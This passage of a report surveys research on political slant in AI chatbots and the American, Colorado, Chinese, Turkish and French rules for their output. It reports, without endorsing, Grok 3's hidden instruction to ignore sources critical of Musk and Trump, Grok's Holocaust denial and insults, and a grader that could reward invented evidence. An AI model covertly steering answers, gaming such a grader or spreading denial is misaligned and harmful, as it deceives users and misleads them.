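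One question was whether the US should keep the death penalty. A model from Alibaba generated an answer in favor of abolishing it, on the grounds that human life is always valuable, and the answer did not mention victims' families or deterrence. People saw it as left-leaning. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people found the answers less slanted and better. In a later round in late summer 2025, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a slant highest for quality.

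Perceived slant is an imperfect measure, because people tend to think that even balanced coverage of a bitter dispute favours their opponents. This tendency would lead Democrats to see a slant to the right, but they mostly saw one to the left, so it is unlikely to explain the whole result.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) tests a definition close to Stray's. Its 7,434 participants judged 1,600 answers to 200 prompts from Reddit users. Every model except Grok got more approval from liberals than from conservatives, and approval was lower for charged prompts.

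### Thirty-word answers and role-play

In June 2026 the Washington Post published a test of six chatbots that seemed to show a much larger slant. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, and one answer contained only right-leaning ones. The left-only share was 70 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40 per cent for Grok 4.3. It was 50 per cent for Arya, which the social media platform Gab says it built on conservative principles. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, gave both sides in 93 per cent of its answers.

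The Post had told the models to write no more than 30 words, in language suitable for a 14- or 15-year-old. A writer on the forum LessWrong repeated the experiment and removed the restrictions one at a time, as described in *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*:

| Condition | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
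| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

A question counted as fringe if fewer than 30 per cent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer or fewer than 30 per cent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. One such question was whether the US should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Few conservatives want that, so a model arguing only against it is little evidence of bias against conservatives.

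The replication is good evidence that the Post's figures don't describe ordinary conversations, since nobody can say much for both sides in 30 words. But it doesn't rule out a slant, because, as one reader of the replication pointed out, a model could always mention both sides and still always recommend the left-wing policy. The writer had two newer models rescore the answers for such preferences. They rated 72.6 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5 per cent of Claude's as at least somewhat favouring the left, even with the fringe questions excluded.

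PoliticsBench tests models in conditions even further from ordinary use. Khetan and Khetan had eight models play a person in 20 scenarios, such as a city declaring itself a sanctuary for immigrants. Each scenario has four stages, in which the character reacts to a conflict, weighs competing loyalties, faces a deadline and explains what they sacrificed. The judges rate every response for five liberal traits, such as egalitarianism, and five conservative ones, such as deference to authority. These ratings produce the score from −100 to 100.

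Seven models leaned left, with average scores between 24.8 and 38.6. Grok averaged −7.8, too close to zero to count as a reliable lean. But if the judges score a balanced answer at 15.5, Claude's 24.8 is only about 9 points left of balance. That correction is rough because it relies on a single balanced answer. The scenarios also pressure the model to take a side. Commitment to a position rose from 3.1 out of 5 for a direct political question to 4.5 in the role-play, so the test measures the values a model gives a character in a dilemma, which may differ from those in its answers to users.

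### Why Grok's ranking changes

Grok has finished near both ends of these rankings:

| Test | What it measured | Grok's result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Equal help with mirrored requests | 96%, second of six models |
| Harrison, on the study by Hall's team | Slant that Americans perceived | Second furthest left of eight companies |
| Hall, later round | Slant that Americans perceived | Furthest left of the major models |
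| *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* | Approval from liberals and conservatives | The only model without a liberal lean |
| The Decoder, on the Post's test | One-sided arguments in very short answers | 40% left-only, but the most right-leaning answers of any model |
| Khetan and Khetan | Values in role-play | Furthest right of eight models |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | Answers to a voter survey | Most conservative on average |

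Much of this disagreement comes from treating different measures as one. A model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still lean one way when answering an open question. Aldahoul and colleagues told models to pretend to be American voters, so their result depends partly on which voter each model imagined.

Averages can also hide strong positions. A model that is far left on some issues and far right on others can average near zero, although few people would call it neutral. In the Post's test, Grok often leaned left but took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, which matched Elon Musk's. Grok's PoliticsBench scores varied more between scenarios than any other model's.

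The models themselves also change. Maxim Lott, whose website Tracking AI gives chatbots the Political Compass Test every day, wrote that in 2023 Google's Bard was among the furthest left. Its successor, Gemini, has since ranked as the most balanced in several of these tests.

### American questions and other languages

Most of these tests use American questions and define left and right by American parties. The Post's test counted support for a single-payer health system as left-leaning, but conservatives in many other English-speaking countries accept public health care. A model trained on text from around the world could therefore seem left-wing in Texas and moderate in Toronto. The American centre also moves over time. The writer on LessWrong notes that many Republicans opposed tariffs before Donald Trump, so a model that has always argued against tariffs may now seem further left.

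Amayuelas and colleagues compared each model's neutral writing with its own arguments for and against a position, rather than with an outside definition of the centre. They had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten meant to be neutral. The researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two sides, then used it to place the neutral passages on a scale from −1 to 1. They could then see whether a model's "neutral" writing about immigration, for example, was closer to its case for or against, and whether this changed between Thai and English.

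Systematic variation was only 12 per cent of the total, and most of the rest came from differences between prompts. Of the systematic variation, language accounted for 62 per cent, topic for 26 per cent and the choice of model for 12 per cent. Language therefore explains about 7.5 per cent of all the variation. No language was consistently more conservative than the others, so a developer can't correct the problem by adjusting each language by a fixed amount.

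The researchers used only one translation of each phrase, so some of the effect may come from the translator's choice of words. To estimate the influence of word choice, they swapped near-synonyms within a language. This moved the score by 0.163 on average, compared with 0.284 for a change of language and 0.085 for a change of model. Word choice is therefore a serious alternative explanation for part of the effect, though probably not all of it.

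In their version of the mirrored-request test, 14.5 per cent of pairs were uneven. Every model did worst on gender, immigration and climate change, where only 60 to 75 per cent of pairs were even-handed. In uneven pairs, the better answer was 11.5 times as likely to support the position as to oppose it. On those three topics, the supporting side is usually the one Americans would call liberal.

### Settled facts and false balance

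Climate change is a difficult topic for such tests because some of the questions have factual answers. Suppose a tester requests one essay arguing that human activity is warming the planet and another arguing that it isn't. Far more evidence supports the first, so Anthropic's grader, which compares the evidence in the two essays, could mark a model down for being accurate. The model could get a better score by inventing evidence for the second essay or leaving some out of the first. A test that pairs two policies, such as a carbon tax and no carbon tax, has less of this problem because people can agree about the warming and still disagree about the tax.

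Truthfulness may even produce a measurable slant. The writer on LessWrong cites a 2024 finding by Fulay and colleagues that training reward models only to be truthful tended to make them lean modestly to the left. A developer therefore can't assume that a perfectly accurate model would score zero on a measure of political slant, though the finding doesn't mean that the left is right about everything.

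The opposite fault is false balance. In February 2024, someone asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and it left the answer up to the individual. Hall uses this example to argue that models should state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming and be neutral only when evidence is mixed or values conflict. He admits that deciding which questions are settled is extremely difficult. OpenAI's test depends on the same decision, because it penalises one-sided answers only where there are several "legitimate" viewpoints.

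Stray's definition has a similar difficulty with the shape of the Earth. He thinks it would be tiresome to include the case for a flat Earth in every answer, but he would include it for a user who believes it, since leaving it out would be disrespectful and the better arguments should win anyway. He would generally include views that many people hold or that have consequences for many people. The result then depends on who chooses the groups to survey, and testers can practically survey only a few, perhaps three to five. This rule also gives people a reason to make a fringe view look more popular than it is.

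### Approximate neutrality and human advisers

Some researchers think no chatbot could be truly neutral. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* argues that what seems neutral to one person may seem biased to another, and that a moderate position is still a political position. Developers must also choose training data and decide how a model should respond, and each choice can introduce bias. Jillian Fisher and colleagues concluded in 2025 that developers can only approximate neutrality.

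That is a good reason not to certify any chatbot as neutral. It is a weaker objection to the tests, because a developer can fix a model that writes worse essays for one side without knowing what perfect neutrality would be. The argument also supports using several measures, since optimising for only one may make a model worse by the others. For example, training a model to refuse political questions would stop it from expressing opinions, but would also remove most of its usefulness.

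Some human speakers have faced similar demands. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial public issues and present contrasting views. Critics said it led many stations to avoid controversy altogether, much as a chatbot can avoid stating opinions by refusing to answer. Newspapers had no such duty, and in 1870 almost 90 per cent of the urban dailies that covered politics advertised a connection to a party.

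The closest human equivalent of a mirrored-request test is probably an experiment in which researchers send employers matching job applications under different names. But those experiments measure discrimination against applicants, and no profession seems to require its members to answer hundreds of pairs of opposed political requests before giving advice. In the tests of open answers described here, researchers gave the prompts only to models, so the results can show that one chatbot is more slanted than another on a particular measure, but not that chatbots are more slanted than teachers, librarians or civil servants. A fair comparison would need judges from opposing parties who did not know whether a person or a chatbot had written each answer.

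## What governments demand of chatbots' views

Since 2025 the US government has required language models sold to federal agencies to be politically neutral, and has proposed treating a hidden slant as deceiving consumers. China regulated chatbots' opinions earlier and more thoroughly. Turkish and French authorities have applied laws written for human speakers to Grok's statements, which raises the question of whom to prosecute.

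### The order on "woke AI"

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed as Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under *truth-seeking*, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under *ideological neutrality*, it must be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

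The order is not very neutral itself. The only dogma it names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which it says includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model that accurately summarised research on unconscious bias would satisfy the first principle, but an official might still decide that it violated the second. The budget office left out the reference to diversity when it restated the second principle five months later.

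The order is also narrower than its title suggests. It covers only the models the government buys, and it advises hesitation about regulating models in the private market. A vendor can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing its system prompt, specification or test results, so even a model with a disclosed political outlook might qualify.

In December 2025, Russell Vought, the director of the budget office, told agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires them to request four things from vendors: an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, user guides, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. For some uses, such as a chatbot that serves the public, an agency may also ask about system prompts, content filters and tests with paired political prompts.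 It may also ask what the vendor changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, such as Colorado's or China's. A vendor that refuses to correct a breach can lose the contract and have to pay for the model's removal. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the director extends it.

Vought's guidance sets no score that a model must reach to count as neutral. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism is serious, because Amayuelas and colleagues found that a model's score can depend heavily on who grades it.

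### Undisclosed steering as deception

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy that would reach chatbots sold to anyone. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) gives the usual test for deception: a company must say, omit or do something that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a way that matters to the consumer's choices. The FTC applies this test to chatbots in four steps:

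1. AI companies represent, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give users the best answer that technology and resources allow.
2. Reasonable consumers therefore expect a system to aim at accuracy, unless they have asked for something else.
3. A company trains or instructs its system to pursue a different aim and does not tell them.
4. Those consumers are now mistaken about what they are using, whatever the company's motive was.

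A company can avoid liability by telling users what its system prioritises. According to the law firm Reed Smith, it would have to do so repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously, and a line buried in the terms of service would not be enough.

The FTC does not count ordinary hallucinations, the false statements that models make up because of their technical limits, as violations of Section 5. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that no country has ever raised money from an inheritance tax. The falsehood alone would not be a violation if the chatbot made it up, but it probably would be if the developer had secretly trained the chatbot to say it because the developer dislikes the tax. The user sees the same sentence in both cases, so investigators would need the company's training records and system prompts to determine which had happened.

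### The clash with Colorado

Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a revised version that will apply from January 2027, according to PPC Land. The original required AI companies to avoid outputs with a *disparate impact*, meaning a worse result for one group, even if unintended. The FTC sees a similar fault in the revised law, which it reads as exposing AI companies to liability for discriminatory outcomes that their customers cause, the law firm Spencer Fane explains. A developer that feared such liability might quietly adjust its model's answers. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says this kind of steering may deceive consumers even if the company was trying to obey state law.

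Whether an adjustment makes software less accurate depends on how accurate it was before. Suppose a hiring program assesses 100 men and 100 women and recommends 40 of the men and 20 of the women. If 40 of the women would do the job well, the program is missing 20 of them, perhaps because it learned from prejudiced managers, and adjusting it to include them makes it more accurate. If only 20 would do it well, because the job needs a licence that fewer of the women hold, recommending 40 makes it less accurate. The FTC's complaint applies only to the second case, where the program was already right.

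The attorneys general of 20 states, including Colorado, and the District of Columbia asked the FTC to drop the proposal. They argue that models have no neutral state to return to, because developers shape them at every stage, and that consumers expect a product to comply with the law (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026). These are good points, but they also claim that no such adjustment reduces accuracy, and the licence example shows that some can. They also object to the exemption for hallucinations because, as the technology improves, a company may be able to prevent hallucinations and choose not to.

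The FTC suggests that Section 5 may override, or *preempt*, state laws that conflict with it. The attorneys general reply that only Congress or the courts can decide that. A developer could probably obey both Section 5 and Colorado's law by adjusting its hiring software and telling employers it has done so. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to answer that Colorado's law still obstructs the federal one, because such adjustments are hard to disclose fully. The firm is also unsure whether a general notice that outputs comply with anti-discrimination law would satisfy the FTC.

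### Objections to the FTC's theory

Three campaign groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), argue that the proposal violates the First Amendment, which bars the government from restricting speech. They compare it to an agency announcing that newspapers have promised to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a prominent warning. Hardly anyone would call that consumer protection. The groups add that a future FTC could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines.

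The groups also dispute the theory's second step. The FTC cites no survey or complaints to show what consumers expect, and the companies make different promises in the advertising it quotes. For example, xAI sells Grok as "truth-seeking", while Anthropic describes Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". The groups would accept a duty to publish system prompts, because a prompt already exists and publishing it does not require the company to confess to an ideology.

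Some organisations that share the FTC's dislike of state AI laws also object. The R Street Institute (2026), which favours light regulation, agrees that differing state rules burden national companies, but argues that Section 5 is "not a blank check for algorithmic speech-policing". The Cato Institute also agrees with the FTC about the free speech problems in state laws, but thinks the agency should be restrained about its own authority.

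Some of these objections may overstate how much the FTC could do. Tech Policy Press notes that the proposal's legal analysis covers claims about chatbots, not claims made by them. On this reading, a company that never promised neutrality faces little legal risk from a left-wing answer. But the FTC infers a promise of accuracy from the nature of AI products, so companies can't be sure they've made no such promise.

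### The best case for the FTC

The theory is most persuasive when a company makes a specific promise and hides an instruction that contradicts it. For example, xAI promoted Grok as truth-seeking, but Grok 3 had an instruction to ignore certain sources critical of Musk and Trump. Ordinary users could not have known about the instruction, and many would have wanted to. People can see that it conflicts with the promise without a theory of political neutrality.

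Users are also poor at protecting themselves, since most people in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues did not notice the writing assistant's slant. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) argues that the integrity of AI systems has become a consumer protection issue because people now rely on them for legal, financial and medical guidance.

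Even the three campaign groups approve of the FTC's earlier cases against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, including one that claimed its chatbot could replace a lawyer. Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to say that it is again targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. That argument would work well against the Grok 3 instruction but badly against Anthropic, which publishes Claude's constitution.

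Comments closed on 31 July, and the FTC would have to vote again to adopt a final policy. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies under the FTC Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which draws on reports by CBS and ABC. Neither broadcaster described the conduct under investigation, and CBS linked the timing to safety concerns, so the investigation may be unrelated to political slant.

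### Moody v. NetChoice and whether training is speech

A court judging the FTC's policy would probably start with *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court decided in July 2024. Florida and Texas had restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts, and NetChoice, a trade association, sued. The Court returned both cases to the lower courts, which had not considered the full range of services the laws covered. But a majority said that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and orders other people's posts in a feed such as Facebook's, and that the government may not "un-bias" private expression to achieve what it considers a better balance.

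Whether this protects the training of a chatbot is disputed. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for three of the nine justices, called the majority's remarks about feeds nonbinding. A chatbot also differs from a feed of posts written by people because it generates new sentences that nobody at the company has read. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked whether a platform still makes an expressive choice if it lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide, said she was not yet prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

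The case for protection is that developers make choices much like an editor's, for example when they write a model's principles. The three campaign groups rely on this comparison and add that users have their own constitutional right to receive what a chatbot produces. The comparison is convincing for a leaning the developer wanted, such as Claude's reticence about abortion, but it is hard to apply to the hostility that appeared in models after training on insecure code, because nobody chose it.

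The FTC wants to pursue deliberate steering and leave accidents alone, but deliberate steering has the best claim to be protected speech. It can avoid this problem only by sticking to false advertising, where the offence is the false promise rather than the slant. Colorado's law is less open to this objection, at least where it governs decisions about jobs or loans, because rejecting an applicant is an act that an employer could not defend as an opinion. The ACLU (2026) similarly treats some uses of AI as protected speech and others as unprotected.

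### China's rules for generated content

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion, damages the national image, promotes ethnic hatred or is false and harmful. They also require providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex and other characteristics. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model and report it to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment.

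A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 describes how a company can test for compliance. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions. But it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of another set, which includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes. A chatbot therefore has to give acceptable answers about politics rather than avoid the subject.

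China's rules are much more detailed than Vought's guidance, and they bind companies that sell nothing to the state. Both governments demand accuracy and an absence of harmful ideology, but an American company can appeal to a constitution that protects its right to disagree with the government about what is accurate or which ideologies are harmful. The Chinese rules are weak by the standard of legitimacy because people who reject the approved answers have no safe way to contest them.

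### Turkish and European responses to Grok

In July 2025, Grok insulted President Erdoğan and Atatürk, Turkey's founder. An Ankara court ordered a block on about 50 offending posts and prosecutors opened an investigation, but Grok itself stayed available. A person who insults the president can face up to four years in prison, but a court can block posts without identifying their author.

Grok also abused Polish politicians that week, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk. Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said that he would report the matter to the European Commission and that freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence. The Commission enforces the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms such as X to assess and reduce the risk that they spread illegal content. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into how X had managed the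 risks of Grok, prompted by sexualised images of real people rather than by political insults.

The French case is closer to an ordinary prosecution for speech. In November 2025 Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. Paris prosecutors added the post to an existing criminal investigation of X. In February 2026 they searched the company's Paris offices and summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews in April. By then the investigation also covered sexual images, so any trial might focus on those images instead of the Holocaust denial.

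### One sentence under three laws

Suppose a private person posts "The Holocaust never happened" on a public website, and a chatbot posts the same words there from its own account without any user asking it to.

| | The person | The chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nobody is liable | Nobody is liable for the sentence, but the company could be for a false promise about its product |
| France | The person is liable, with up to a year in prison and a fine of €45,000 | Somebody may be liable, but it is unclear who |
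| China | The person may be liable if the authorities treat the post as inciting ethnic hatred | The company that provides the service is liable |

Holocaust denial is not a crime in the United States, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. A person who posted a denial would be liable only if the post did something more, such as threaten somebody. If a chatbot wrote the same thing, the FTC would probably regard it as a hallucination unless the developer had secretly trained the model to say it. If a federal agency had bought the model, the statement would also breach the truth-seeking principle. The main uncertainty is whether courts would accept the FTC's theory.

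France has punished public denial of the Holocaust since the Gayssot Act of 1990. For material published online, the publication's director is liable first, provided that someone fixed the message's content before it went out. Otherwise the author is liable, or the producer of the service if there is no author. Nobody at the company approved the chatbot's post in advance, and a court cannot convict a model, which leaves the producer. But French press law generally excludes companies from criminal liability for such offences, so prosecutors would need to name a person. They might also have to show that this person intended the denial, which would be difficult if the post surprised everyone at the company. Prosecutors would have a stronger case against a user who had coaxed the chatbot into writing it.

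China has no offence of Holocaust denial. Its criminal law punishes incitement of ethnic hatred, but it is uncertain whether one sentence about European history would qualify, and a platform might just delete it. If a chatbot wrote the sentence, the Interim Measures would make its provider responsible as the producer of the content. A regulator would not need to prove intent, because the sentence is false and arguably promotes ethnic hatred. It is unclear whether the regulator would act, since the topic matters less to it than criticism of the Communist Party.

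### Stricter and more lenient treatment

In this example, China treats the chatbot more strictly than the person, who doesn't have to answer 1,000 questions acceptably before posting on a website. The authorities want to control a public service's answers before anyone reads them because such a service can influence many people at once.

The American measures mostly hold chatbots to standards that already apply to people. A citizen may hide a political agenda from his neighbours, while the FTC would object if a chatbot's maker hid one from its customers, but that is because the maker is selling something. A tutoring company that advertised impartial teachers and secretly paid them to promote a party could face the same charge of deception. The government can already restrict what its own employees say on duty, so its demand for neutral software resembles one it makes of people. Under discrimination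 law, an employer is liable whether a manager or a program discriminates against applicants. The attorneys general mention iTutorGroup, which paid $365,000 after its software rejected older applicants.

The law is more lenient towards machines than towards people where liability depends on a state of mind. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because Walters had not shown that the company was at fault and because the journalist had reason to doubt the answer. A person who invented the same accusation would have known it was false, which is usually enough to establish fault.

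French law may contain a further gap, because the Gayssot Act covers only public statements. Someone who denies the Holocaust to a friend at dinner does not commit the offence. A court might likewise treat a chatbot's answer to one user as private, or it might decide that the answer is public because anyone can use the service. If the court treated such answers as private, a chatbot could repeat the denial to a million users without anyone committing the offence, even though a person who posted it publicly once would commit it.
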